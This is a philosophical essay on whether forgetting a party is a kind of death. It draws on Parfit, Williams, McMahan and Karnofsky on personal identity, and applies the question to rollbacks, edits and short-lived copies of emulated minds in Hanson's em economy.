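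Other researchers still find the older description useful. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* describes people with severe amnesia whose sense of continuous experience was impaired. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Craver and colleagues accept that K.C. could not relive his past or imagine his future, and dispute only the claim that he was unaware of having a past and a future.

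### A whole life and one missing evening

Before his accident, K.C. was a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands. Afterward he was calm and content, and other people noticed the change. His injury had damaged much more than his hippocampus, so nobody can say how much of the change came from losing his memories. Clive Wearing, another man with severe amnesia, is known for dramatic gestures and loud exclamations. Craver and colleagues say that no study has found a temperament typical of amnesia.

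The accident may have harmed K.C. even though he was content afterward. Without it, he might have been just as content and also able to remember his dead brother, rather than only know that he had had one. But K.C. was in a very different position from the adult in Nagel's example, whose injury left him like a contented infant. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that K.C. kept his language and general intelligence and was friendly and cooperative. An objective-list theorist would find plenty of good in his life, even though he remembered no particular events.

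If K.C. could care about his future without being able to relive any of his past, the guest will hardly stop caring about theirs after forgetting one evening. This is a good reason to place a low value on the memory of an ordinary party. But much of what K.C. lost was the ability to form new memories and to imagine what he would do next, which the guest still has. We therefore can't work out the guest's loss by dividing K.C.'s by the number of evenings in his life.

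The guest may be worse off than K.C. in one way, because a single gap is easy to notice. A guest who remembers putting on their coat and then waking up at noon knows that something is missing in between.

### Traces outside the head

Even if the guest doesn't notice the gap, other things may reveal it, such as photographs, a taxi payment, an unfamiliar number in their phone, or a message sent at one in the morning. The new friend may call. The worker may find a finished report with their own name on it and a colleague's questions about it.

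Such traces can reveal a gap in memory that a person could not have discovered alone. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes a 27-year-old man who woke one morning not knowing who he was. He learned his name and profession from an identity card in his wallet. Most of his memories came back after about two days, but he still could not remember the previous four and a half years. He had been in business for only about four years, so he had presumably forgotten his whole career.

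Dissociative amnesia is a loss of personal memories, usually of traumatic or stressful events, that neither brain damage nor drugs can explain. *Memory and Self* lists significant distress or trouble with work or other parts of life among its symptoms. This is weak evidence of how upsetting a memory gap usually is, because someone who lost a few hours and didn't mind would be unlikely to see a doctor about it.

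How much the discovery upsets the guest probably depends on what they fear happened. A guest who finds an unexplained bruise has much more to worry about than one who finds a note in their own handwriting saying that they had a lovely time and had agreed to forget it. The note would not bring back the memory, but it would reassure the guest that nothing bad had happened.

### Which erasures could leave later life unchanged?

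Probably very few experiences leave nothing behind when a person loses the memory of them. A new dislike, a little skill gained through practice or a message on somebody's phone will usually outlast the memory. The likeliest exceptions are dull evenings spent alone, which most people would soon have forgotten anyway.

A full rollback would leave no trace of the erased experience in an em. The em could not wake up sad about a quarrel it had forgotten, or dread a client it could not remember meeting. But if an em was saved at eight o'clock on its way to a party and restored at midnight, it would still be looking forward to the party and would want to know why it was suddenly so late. To prevent this, the operator would have to use a copy saved before the invitation arrived, which would also erase everything else the em had experienced since then.

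Removing every inner trace can also make an erasure more harmful. Suppose the em's new liking for the stranger would lead to a friendship worth 5 units, but only if the em keeps that liking.

| Course of events | The evening | Recollection | Friendship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party, remembered | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Party, then selective edit | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
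| Party, then rollback | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The selective edit leaves the em 3 units worse off than if it remembered the party, and the rollback leaves it 8 units worse off. After a frightening evening, the selective edit could be the more harmful of the two, because it might leave the em afraid without knowing why, while a rollback would also remove the fear.

Even after a rollback, the stranger might write the next morning to ask for the rest of the song that the stranger and the em had been learning together. The restored em would not know who the stranger was or that there had been a song.

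## Is a forgotten evening a kind of death?

At midnight the party guest is awake, enjoying the music and planning to phone the stranger they met in the kitchen the next day. In the morning, the guest will remember none of this. Some people find that more disturbing than losing a few pleasant memories, because it can seem as if the person at the party stopped existing when the guest fell asleep.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a similar experience. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but later unable to remember the second half of it. He calls that half-hour, which ended when he fell asleep, a *branch line*, meaning a stretch of mental life that continues from the past but not into the later self.

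Suppose that during the half-hour he decides how to solve a practical problem that has been worrying him. He will wake up with neither the memory nor the intention, so he has to write to himself as he would to another person, and leave the letter where he is bound to see it. Parfit had no memory of ever doing this, but he once found such a letter under his razor.

A letter can pass on a decision but not the will to carry it out. In the morning Parfit reads the letter as advice from somebody he trusts and has to make up his mind again. The guest might read the note "ring Sam, you got on brilliantly" and not feel like ringing a person they can't remember meeting.

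### What the night leaves in place

Parfit measures how closely a person at one time is tied to a person at another by counting the direct connections between them. Remembering an experience is one such connection, and so is carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. He calls having these connections *psychological connectedness*, which comes in degrees. It is strong if there are at least half as many connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old man can be continuous with the boy he was even if few direct connections remain.

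Parfit says that on the branch line he was not psychologically continuous with himself the next day. That seems too strong by his own definition. At midnight the guest speaks English, loves their sister, distrusts their boss and remembers school, and all of this will still be true in the morning. Parfit thinks several thousand connections might hold from one day to the next. If the usual number is 5,000 and the forgotten hours would have supplied 50 of them, the guest keeps 4,950, and strong connectedness requires only half the usual number, or 2,500.

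The philosopher Jeff McMahan's reply to his colleague John Broome supports this. Broome imagined a woman who at 95 remembers being 30 but remembers little of being 90. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan points out that her memories of being 30 must also have been in her brain at 90, or she could not have them at 95. Similarly, every old memory the guest has in the morning was in the guest's brain at midnight. The morning guest remembers nothing of midnight but still shares almost a whole life's memories with the midnight guest.

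McMahan also counts memories that are in the brain but that the person can't recall, since people don't lose their connections to the past whenever they fall asleep. If the guest's brain still holds a record of the party, even that connection may be intact.

Unlike after a blackout, the em restored by a rollback has nearly all the same beliefs and memories as the em at midnight, but they come from the copy saved at eight, and nothing in the em at midnight helped to produce them. Whether they still connect the two depends on whether one mental state must help cause another for them to be connected. According to McMahan, in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, Parfit came to accept late in life that two sufficiently similar mental states could be connected even if neither affected the other. On that view, a rollback cuts few more connections than a blackout does. If a connection does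 require one state to help cause the other, a rollback cuts every connection between the em at midnight and the em restored in the morning.

### A few days left on Earth

Parfit used the sleeping pill to defend his view of a much more alarming case. He imagined a scanner on Earth that records the state of his brain and body and destroys them, and a machine on Mars that uses the recording to build an exact replica. A newer scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He can see and talk to the replica on a screen, and the replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book.

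Parfit denies that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death, though most people would say he does. He thinks that what matters in survival is for someone to be psychologically connected and continuous with you, even if that person isn't you. The replica is continuous with Parfit as he was that morning before the scan, just as the man who woke up after the pill was continuous with Parfit as he was before the missing half-hour. Parfit thinks it matters little that the two lives overlap for a few days, though he agrees that an overlap of forty years would matter. He admits that this is one of the cases in which his view is hardest to believe.

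In *Personal identity and division*, a handout for philosophy students, Speaks (2018) explains why the comparison is supposed to be reassuring. People don't find the idea of such a pill terrifying. They might think it only slightly better to remember the missing thoughts.

The comparison can also work against Parfit. Anyone who is sure that the man on Earth is about to die could conclude that the half-hour before sleep ended in a small death too. But the cases differ in ways that matter to most people:

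| | Pill, blackout or selective edit | Rollback | Survivor of the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later memory of the branch line | None | None | None |
| Source of the later self's older memories | The same brain or em throughout | The copy saved beforehand | The scan |
| How the branch line ends | Sleep, or the edit itself | The operator restores the saved state | Heart failure |

The pill is weak evidence that dying on Earth would be nearly as good as surviving. The man who took the pill will wake up, but the man on Earth will feel his heart fail and then feel nothing more. A defender of the ordinary view can therefore say that the pill is harmless only because the same man wakes up. The defender can't say the same of a rollback without some account of when a restored em is the same em.

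### Did the person who woke up go to the party?

Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about what makes someone the same person over time. One old proposal, often attributed to John Locke, is that a past person was you only if you can remember an experience that person had. This implies that the guest who wakes up with no memory of the party never went to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that it also implies that you have never existed while unconscious and that the person asleep in your bed last night was someone else. Parfit objected that he couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had certainly done so.

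The usual repair is to allow chains of memory. An old woman has forgotten paying a library fine as a student, but she remembers her career as a lawyer, and as a lawyer she remembered the fine. This doesn't obviously help the guest, because no later self ever remembers midnight. A chain could connect the guest at midnight to the guest in the morning only by going back to eight o'clock and then forward again, since both remember arriving then. But the man on Earth and his replica also share memories of an earlier morning, so this kind of chain would make them one person, even though they can talk to each other.

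Most philosophers who base personal identity on psychological continuity count much more than memory as part of it. Beliefs and preferences, for example, continue through dreamless sleep and help cause the ones a person wakes up with. On this view, someone who forgets a party is still the person who attended it.

Eric Olson and other *animalists* reach the same answer more directly. They hold that human beings are biological organisms, and most of them think an organism survives through physical continuity, which requires no mental link. The animal that went to the party came home and slept, and it would have survived even if it had forgotten its entire life. Animalism has little bearing on ems, since it is a view about human people and is compatible with the idea that some other people might not be organisms.

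Parfit thinks identity matters less than both sides suppose. He proposes that the value to someone of their relation to a later person depends on how strongly the two are connected and on what the later person is like. He imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the resulting person, but he would welcome the change. By this reasoning, a guest who forgot a humiliating evening would lose a few connections and might still be better off.

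But Parfit thinks connections matter. Suppose you knew that in two days you would remember nothing from before tomorrow. A chain of memories would still link you to your past, yet Parfit thinks most people would deeply regret the loss. People want to go on loving those they love and want their lives to have some unity, and forgetting one evening barely affects either.

Under some definitions, a being did end when the guest fell asleep. Thomas Nagel described a *day-person*, who exists only as long as one unbroken stream of consciousness and so dies on falling asleep. Parfit accepts that day-persons exist in this sense, but he thinks the boundaries between them are unimportant, because sleep does not break psychological continuity. We could also define a "party-person" who exists from the first unrecorded minute until sleep, but the definition alone would give the guest no reason to dread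 going to bed.

### A headache the guest will not understand

How people feel about future pain also indicates whether they expect to be around for it. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagines that a captor tells him he will be tortured tomorrow. He is frightened. The captor adds that by then Williams will have forgotten the announcement. This is no comfort, because people who have forgotten that pain is coming can still suffer it. The captor then says that Williams will also have forgotten everything else he now remembers. Williams is still afraid, since he can easily imagine waking up after an accident in great pain and with total amnesia.

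The man says he will also give Williams false memories, then ones that fit the life of another living person, then ones copied from that person's brain. Williams cannot find a step at which it would make sense to stop being afraid. Losing his memories gives him something else to dread, and he describes the result as "a double ground of horror".

Suppose a friend tells the guest at midnight to expect a splitting headache at noon, by which time the guest won't remember the party. The guest would still have good reason to drink a glass of water. If the person at the party were about to die, someone else would have the headache, and the guest would be drinking the water for that person's sake.

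Williams chose physical pain because it depends little on a person's character or beliefs. He accepts that other prospects are different. Someone may look forward to a meeting because of what they remember about the other person, and if those memories will be gone, they no longer have the same reason. The guest at midnight can't look forward in the same way to seeing Sam again. They might like Sam just as much at the next meeting, but it won't be the reunion they imagined.

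The same paper pairs the torture case with one that supports the opposite conclusion. Two people enter a machine that moves each one's memories and character into the other's body. Beforehand, they have to decide which body will receive $100,000 and which will be tortured. This story suggests that each should want the money to go to the body that will have their memories and character. Williams could not reconcile the two stories and admitted that he did not know which choice would be wise. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* argues that the torture story does not prove that self-interested concern requires physical continuity. The guest doesn't have to choose between the stories, because the body that wakes up will be the guest's own and will have almost all of the guest's memories and character.

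Williams objects to the idea of partial survival. An observer can call a case borderline, but the person facing it has to expect something. If Williams is told that it is undecidable whether he will be the one in pain, he can't sensibly fear the pain, ignore it, or expect to feel half of it. Parfit replies that the question "am I about to die?" may have no answer, and that we can still know everything that will happen. This reply may be less satisfying to a patient than to a philosopher. But the guest is missing only one evening, which hardly seems enough to make his survival even a borderline case.

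### What the guest has at stake at midnight

McMahan offers a way to measure how much the guest at midnight should care about the future. He holds that the strength of a person's interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be, and on how closely the person is now tied to the self who will receive it. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

**Present interest = size of the future benefit × strength of the ties**

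The strength of these ties ranges from 0 to 1. They include the connections and continuity that Parfit describes, but McMahan requires the same working brain to sustain them. If a perfect replica replaced him, he would therefore have no self-interested reason to care about the future. He calls an interest measured this way a *time-relative interest*.

McMahan developed the idea to explain why some deaths are worse than others. If the badness of a death depended only on the amount of good life lost, the worst time to die would be just after coming into existence. Most people think dying at thirty is a greater misfortune than dying as a fetus, and McMahan agrees, because a fetus has almost no psychological ties to the adult it would become.

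McKerlie (2005), in a review of McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, describes a case that applies the account to memory loss. A patient has a fatal disease, and the only cure causes complete and permanent amnesia and a radical change of personality. McMahan thinks the patient has only a weak interest in the good things that would happen after the cure. For such a patient, the cure might be hardly better than dying.

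McMahan nevertheless shares Williams's intuition about pain. He thinks that if his memories, beliefs and desires were about to vanish while his brain stayed conscious, he would still have reason to fear torture immediately afterwards, but much less reason, if any, to look forward to pleasures in the distant future. So even if forgetting broke nearly every psychological connection between the guest and their later self, the guest would still have reason to care about the headache.

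The account implies that forgetting one evening is a very small harm. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 5 units, and losing the memory of the party weakens the guest's ties to the following days by 1 per cent, or 50 connections in 5,000. The guest's interest in the next thirty days falls from 150 units to 148.5. After that, the difference shrinks towards nothing, because the guest would have forgotten most of the evening by then. If the guest died at midnight instead, they would lose perhaps fifty years of such days, or about 91,000 units. Even if weaker ties to old age halved that figure, the guest would lose roughly 30,000 times as much by dying as by forgetting.

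The missing 1.5 units are not a loss in lifetime well-being either. McMahan stresses that his account is about what it is rational for someone to care about at a particular time, not how good their life is. The guest will still enjoy all 150 units of well-being in the next month, but at midnight they have slightly less reason to look forward to it.

An average can hide the few ties that matter most to the guest at midnight. If the guest has just decided to leave a miserable job, or fallen in love, the forgotten hours contain something that might have changed the next twenty years. Losing it would be serious, but the guest could reduce this loss, unlike that of death, by writing a letter or telling a friend.

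### If forgetting were death, people would die all the time

The strongest reason to doubt that forgetting is a kind of death is that it happens so often. *The Slow Death of the Self*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer lives, says we forget 98 per cent of what we experience within a few weeks. It traces the figure to one man's experiments on himself in the late 1800s, which later researchers have repeated. The exact number is unreliable because experiences are much harder to count than the items in a memory test. But few people could describe what they did on an ordinary Tuesday evening two months ago.

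Forgetting an evening is either not death or a kind of death that people undergo constantly without much reason to mind. People lose all memory of most ordinary evenings within months. If a person died whenever all memory of a stretch of their life disappeared, each of them would have died hundreds of times. But a person who has forgotten an evening is plainly still alive, and people don't treat such forgetting as a death.

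A defender of the death view can reply that ordinary forgetting is gradual. On Wednesday you remember Tuesday's dinner, and the memory affects what you do: you finish the leftovers, apologise for a remark, or decide never to cook fish again. By the time the memory fades, the evening has helped shape who you are. A blackout prevents this, because you wake up on Wednesday with no memory of Tuesday night to act on.

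This difference is real and explains why losing a fresh memory can be worse than losing an old one. But it doesn't make the sudden loss a death, because people forget things suddenly and completely without anyone supposing that they have died. Parfit mentions that people never remember their last few experiences before being knocked unconscious. A climber knocked unconscious in a fall will not remember what her companion shouted just before. If sudden memory loss were death, the climber would have died on the mountain, and the woman who woke up in hospital would be a different person.

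A sudden loss doesn't always remove every trace either. Feelings, skills and dislikes can outlast a memory that lasted only minutes. The patients who forgot the films, for example, stayed sad. The guest may wake up humming a song they learned at the party, while a dull evening that faded gradually may have left nothing. So if what matters is whether an evening leaves traces, losing one to a blackout can be less of a loss than gradually forgetting an ordinary one.

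The reply clearly succeeds only for a full rollback, which removes every trace of the evening from the em at once. Even then, the missing traces show only that the evening had no effect on the later em, which doesn't settle whether the em at midnight survived. A person could sit in a waiting room for an hour and come out exactly as they would have if the hour had never happened, without having died there.

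One could also accept that ordinary forgetting is a little like death and conclude that it is worse than people think. Fight Aging! leans this way. Its author remembers little of the man he was in Britain a few decades ago, or of the man he was when he later came to the United States, and wonders whether those men are dead. He adds that if everyone else had perfect memory, we would treat a person who forgot nearly everything as ill and look for a cure.

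He may be right that better memories would improve people's lives. But he compares someone who forgets almost everything with someone who forgets nothing, and the guest has lost only four hours more than their friends. Parfit thought his connections to himself tomorrow were not much closer than his connections to himself next month, even though by next month he would have forgotten most of today. If Parfit was right, the memories of any one day make up very little of what connects people to their future.

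### Living without a continuous self

A person can also accept that people are constantly coming to an end and not be troubled by it. In *What counts as death?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky holds that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and somebody else takes his place. It only feels as though one self continues, because each new person has memories of the earlier ones. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends and family, since they share his personality and will carry on his relationships and projects.

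On this view, the guest at midnight would be gone a moment later even if the next morning's guest remembered the party perfectly. Forgetting the evening makes the morning guest slightly less similar to the midnight one, but the morning guest still has the same friends and can continue the same work. Forgetting would matter only if it ended something that began at the party and that the midnight guest would have wanted to continue.

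Karnofsky supports the view partly by looking back at the man he was ten years ago, who feels to him like a different person whose memories he happens to have. He thinks his relation to himself a minute from now must be the same kind of thing, only much closer. This step is open to question, because even if someone seems very different after ten years, it doesn't follow that a new person begins every minute.

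He expects many people to find the idea horrifying, and suggests they try believing it for a week. He thinks they would soon feel normal again, because concern for future selves leads to much the same decisions as concern for oneself. By contrast, *So It Goes* argues that giving up belief in an enduring self would change people far more radically than Parfit imagined, and that philosophical argument alone cannot bring this about. Parfit reported that he came to care less about his own future, but said he would still be greatly distressed to learn that he was going to be in great pain.

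That distress is a problem for comparing future selves to friends. Parfit notes that he might be more upset to hear that someone he loved would suffer than to hear that he would himself, but he would not *anticipate* their pain as he would his own. The guest at midnight anticipates the headache. If the person who wakes up tomorrow is only a close relation, the guest must either give up that feeling or explain why it is appropriate towards this relation and nobody else. Parfit found no argument that settled whether people have special reason to care about their own futures if a self consists only of psychological and physical links.

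Duplication gives another reason to doubt that a single self continues through a life. If a machine made two identical copies of the guest, each would remember arriving at the party, and there might be no fact about which was really the guest. People may feel that there must be such a fact only because human minds evolved in a world without duplicates. Someone who accepts this could care about later people based on how similar they are to themselves now, and tomorrow's guest will be extremely similar to the guest at midnight.

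But similarity doesn't explain what a person should expect to experience. If a hundred slightly different copies of the guest were about to wake up, it would be hard to say what it meant for the guest to have a good chance of being one of them, though people seem to expect to wake up as someone in particular. Until somebody explains this, it is reasonable to be cautious about any procedure that destroys the original and keeps a copy. The guest who had too much to drink doesn't face that decision, because only one person will wake up.

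## Is ending a copy of a mind after a task the same as forgetting the task?

An operator who can save an em (an emulated mind) can also copy it. The operator can send a copy to the party, end the copy at midnight and let the first em carry on from eight o'clock. The em that wakes up tomorrow will then never have gone to the party. Robin Hanson's essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?* discusses whether ending the copy is a death. He also wrote about short-lived copies in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by ems.

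### Copies made for an hour's work

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander summarises Hanson's book in *Book Review*. Hanson assumed that brain emulations, or "ems", would arrive before advanced AI. That now looks unlikely, but the argument about copies doesn't depend on which comes first. In Hanson's economy, an employer with a thousand vacancies for programmers finds one excellent programmer and copies her a thousand times. Every other employer can do the same, so wages fall to the cost of renting the computer that an em runs on. Employers then have a strong reason not to pay ems for hours spent resting.

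Ems would need rest, because an accurate emulation of a brain would get tired too. Hanson cites research finding that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. After an hour's work, an em would be 6 per cent below its best and would need a six-minute break to recover. So he expects employers to design many tasks to take about an hour, and many spurs to last about that long.

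Alexander describes an emulated surgeon, or "em", that performs five surgeries a day. It sleeps for one full night, and the operator saves it in the morning. When it gets tired, it finishes the current surgery, the operator deletes it, and a rested copy starts the next one. No copy needs another night's sleep. In a stranger scheme, a "trunk" em takes a holiday every day. Each morning the operator makes a thousand copies of it, which work for twenty-four hours before the operator deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the company's ems are at work.

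An employer could also give ems holidays without deleting anyone. Alexander mentions running an em a thousand times faster during its week off, so that it returns to work in about ten minutes. But a week's holiday takes roughly the same amount of computing at any speed, and each worker would need its own. By ending the copies, the employer avoids most of this computing, because one trunk em's holiday serves a thousand workers.

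### Why the copies might not mind

Hanson expects ems to be unusually relaxed about deletion. As Alexander explains the idea, an em with a thousand other copies in the world would feel that going to sleep and not waking up was like handing the work back to another version of itself.

Selection would make this attitude common even if it started out rare. Suppose that ten ems in a hundred feel this way and the other ninety refuse to have copies made and ended. If employers make a thousand spurs from each of the ten, about 99 per cent of all ems will be relaxed about being ended. Alexander points out that this forecast hardly depends on whether the relaxed ems are right. A world full of contented spurs would therefore be poor evidence that ending them is harmless, because they would have been selected for that attitude.

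In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the review, Hanson presents himself as an expert on what would happen if ems became cheap, but claims less expertise on how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. He could be right about how ems would feel, and the copies could still lose a great deal.

### Four ways to leave an em without the party

Suppose an em is invited to a party from eight until midnight, and its operator wants an em with no memory of the party to carry on afterwards. The operator could arrange this in four ways.

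In operation A, the operator saves the em at eight, runs it through the party, deletes its midnight state and reloads the saved one. In operation B, the operator pauses the original at eight, runs a copy through the party, ends the copy and resumes the original. In operation C, the em goes to the party and the operator then deletes only its record of the party. In operation D, the original stays at home reading while a copy goes to the party, and the operator ends the copy at midnight.

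| | A: save and reload | B: pause and copy | C: edit | D: run both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds running during the party | One | One | One | Two |
| Source of the next day's em | Eight o'clock state | Eight o'clock state | Midnight state, edited | Original, after its evening at home |
| What the next day's em remembers of the evening | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Reading at home |
| Other traces of the party in that em | None | None | Most remain | None |

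Operation A is a rollback, operation C is a selective edit, and the copies in B and D are spurs. Someone enjoys the party in all four, so the evening is worth 10 units in each. The disagreement is about what happens at midnight to whoever enjoyed it.

### Which file is the original?

Operation A sounds like forgetting and operation B sounds like killing a copy. But a computer could carry out either of them like this:

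1. Store the em's eight o'clock state in two files.
2. Run one of the files until midnight.
3. Delete that file.
4. Run the other file.

In A, the operator thinks of the file that runs first as the em and the other as a backup. In B, she thinks of the first file as a copy and the other as the original. Two people watching the same screen could describe the same events in these two ways. If the operator forgot which description she had in mind, she couldn't find out by examining the files.

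The hardware can also be the same in both cases. In A, the em stays on its usual machine and the backup goes to a disk. In B, the operator can move the paused original to the disk and run the copy on the machine. If the original is whichever em stays on the machine, then the original went to the party in B too, even if the operator calls it the copy.

The em at the party must also believe the same things in both cases. An em that expects to forget the evening by tomorrow may dance all night, while one that expects to end at midnight may spend the evening watching the clock. Those would be different computations, and the first party might be worth 10 units and the second −5. To keep A and B identical, the operator would have to explain the procedure before eight in words that are true of both cases.

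In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) asks what would justify calling only one of two entities the real you if both would respond to every situation exactly as you would. The two files meet that condition at eight o'clock. By midnight one of them contains four more hours of experience, but this doesn't weaken its claim to be the original.

If A and B can be the same events, then one can't be harmless and the other a death. But we can't tell from the comparison which they are. If a rollback is only forgetting, then ending the copy is harmless, but if ending the copy kills it, then a rollback kills too. Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party supports the harmless reading only if the forgetful guest is like the em in A. The guest is more like the em in C, because the person who wakes up developed from the person who was at the party.

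### What should the em expect?

An em facing operation A might say at half past seven, "I'll go to the party, and then I'll find that I've forgotten it." If it faced B, it might say, "Either I'll be the copy and end at midnight, or I'll be the original and miss the party." The first forecast is mildly annoying and the second is frightening. But if the events are the same, at most one of the forecasts can be right, unless no fact decides between them.

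Aaronson raises the same difficulty about a scanner like the one in Parfit's Mars story. If the original stays alive on Earth, the traveller might seem to have at best an even chance of waking up on Mars. Aaronson asks whether making a thousand copies on Mars would improve the odds.

He uses a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how hard such odds are to work out. You are asleep in a white hospital room while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes them all in separate, identical rooms. You wake in a white room. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? Many people say one half, because the coin was fair.

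Now suppose that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue and only one is white. You again wake up in a white room. Anyone who answered one half before should now be almost certain that the coin landed tails, since a copy made after heads would almost always wake up in a blue room:

**P(tails, given a white room) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.999**

Many people find this as hard to accept as the alternative answer to the first puzzle, that the thousand copies make heads a thousand times more likely than tails. But Aaronson, following Bostrom, thinks it is inconsistent to insist on one half in both puzzles.

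The trunk em has this problem every night. It goes to bed after a day on the beach, and the next morning one em wakes up to another holiday while a thousand wake up to a day's work. If every waking counts equally, it should expect to wake up to work with a probability of 1,000 in 1,001. It can't check this against experience, because it would remember only holidays no matter how many copies had worked.

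### From a small edit to a full reload

The difference between an edit and a reload may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose the party made a thousand changes to the em, and Operation C removes only one, the record of the evening. The operator could then remove the em's new liking for Sam, the half-learned song, the tiredness, and so on until all thousand changes were gone. At that point the em's mind would exactly match the eight o'clock file. If the em survived the first edit, it is hard to say which later edit killed it.

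Someone who thinks that each state of a mind must come from the one before could answer that the em survived all thousand edits, whereas a reload discards the midnight em and starts an older one. But a computer can reload a saved file by rewriting only the parts that have changed since the save, which would do in one step what the thousand edits did one at a time. Old memories that the party had not altered would stay where they were, so the next day's em would get them from the midnight em. A rollback might therefore cut every causal link between the two ems or leave most of them intact, depending on how the software restores files, and it would be odd if an em's survival depended on that.

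Arguments by small steps can mislead, since a man can go bald even though losing any one hair never makes him bald. If the operator removed all of the em's memories one at a time, the result would be terrible even though no single step was. The edits described here are less alarming because they stop once the em's mind is back to how it was at eight o'clock.

B becomes close to D if the original's next few hours happen during the party instead of after the copy ends. If the two ems have no contact, this change need not affect what either of them experiences. Somebody who thinks B is harmless but D is not would have to explain why the timing matters.

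Even so, D looks least like forgetting. At midnight the original is at home and remembers the whole evening. It never had a record of the party to lose. Only the copy could remember the party, and the copy stops. D reduces the number of running minds from two to one, while A and B each have one mind running before midnight and one after. Counting files instead of running minds would not help a critic, because deleting a backup that has never run also leaves one file fewer, and that backup has had no experiences.

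### What the copy stands to lose

Views about survival give different verdicts on the em that is dancing at one minute to midnight:

| View | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person survives only if a later self remembers the experience | Does not survive | Does not survive | Does not survive |
| Each state of the mind must grow out of the one before | Ends, unless the reload keeps the unchanged parts | Survives | Ends |
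| A person survives as long as a close enough copy runs | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Parfit: connections matter more than identity | Small loss | Smaller loss | Small loss, because the two lives overlap for only four hours |

The view that an em survives in any close enough copy treats it rather like a novel, which lasts as long as somebody has a copy. This fits the attitude of Hanson's relaxed ems. It also implies, awkwardly, that in D one person is enjoying a party and reading quietly at home at the same moment, though neither copy knows what the other is feeling.

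The comparative account of harm can't settle the matter, because applying it requires knowing whose life to add up. If the dancing em and the next day's em are the same person, ending the party's branch takes from that person the 8 units already counted for a rollback. If the copy is a person in its own right, ending it takes away roughly 91,000 units, more than ten thousand times as much, which is what the guest would lose by dying at midnight with fifty years ahead.

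Even a small doubt matters when the stakes are this unequal. An operator who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the copy is a separate person should expect a loss of about 910 units from ending it, whereas the party was worth only 10. Parfit would reject this calculation because, on his view, there may be no hidden fact about identity to assign a probability to.

The sum also assumes that the copy could have lived for fifty years. If the operator could run the copy for only four hours or not at all, the copy got 10 units it would not otherwise have had. But once the party is over, the operator faces a different choice, as does the host who deletes guests' memories. The copy already exists at midnight, so the alternative to ending it is to let it go on.

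Theories of well-being disagree less about this case than theories of identity do. A hedonist counts the pleasures the copy would have had. A desire theorist can add that the copy wanted to phone Sam tomorrow, and an objective-list theorist can add that a friendship has been cut short. Harman's list of harms includes death, so on her account the question is whether ending the copy is a death.

How long the copy has been running matters on nearly every view. Alexander describes thousands of copies of an em that pool their savings for retirement. At retirement, all but one disappear, and the survivor, chosen at random, is left with a fortune. If the copies had separated thirty years earlier, each of the others would lose thirty years of friendships and habits that the survivor never shared. Even if this counted as forgetting, it would be severe, since a person who woke up with no trace of the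 past thirty years might not recognise their own children. So someone who thinks that ending an hour-old copy is no worse than forgetting an hour can still think that ending a thirty-year-old copy is dreadful.

### Where the drugged guest is a poor guide

The guest who blacks out wakes up in the same body, so anything the guest does at midnight for the sake of tomorrow, such as drinking a glass of water, will help the person who wakes up. A copy at the party can do almost nothing to help the original that resumes afterwards. The original won't have a headache if the copy drinks too much, or know the rest of the song if the copy learns it. The copy could leave a letter, as Parfit did after his sleeping pill, but the em it was writing to would never have been in the room. The same is true of the em in A, so the guest's case is a poor guide to both rollbacks and spurs.

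The guest's brain also keeps traces of the evening that the guest can't recall, whereas an original keeps nothing of its spur's work except what the spur hands over. If a spur spends eight hours on a set of accounts, the original receives the finished accounts but doesn't benefit from the practice. Alexander's surgeon suits the scheme because nothing carries over from one day to the next. A trainee surgeon would be a bad candidate because the operator would delete everything it learned.

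The largest difference between taking the drug and ending a copy is that ending the copy cuts off a life that could have continued. One person wakes up after the party whether or not the guest remembers it, so the guest loses only an evening's memories. An operator who ends a copy at midnight could instead have kept it running alongside the other one.

### Aaronson's backups

Aaronson is more lenient about deleting a copy, provided that other copies exist. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives or ideas, except perhaps by their owner. Destroying something is worse the more valuable it is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. He thinks this explains what is wrong with murder and with burning the Library of Alexandria. On his view, deleting the last copy of an em should therefore count as murder. If other copies exist, somebody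 can restore the deleted one from backup, so deleting it is "at worst like property damage".

He wanted a rule that people could apply without first deciding whether ems are conscious. He also considers that quantum physics may prevent anyone from copying a biological brain exactly, which would make every human being a last copy.

A backup from eight o'clock doesn't meet the condition, because it can't restore the em as it was at midnight. The em's memories of the four hours in between exist nowhere else. For an em with forty years of memories, that is about one part in 88,000 of its life, so by Aaronson's standard ending the copy usually destroys very little. It would destroy more if the copy had spent the evening composing a song and had written none of it down. Deleting the old backup and keeping the midnight em would lose almost nothing, since the midnight em remembers nearly everything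 the backup contains.

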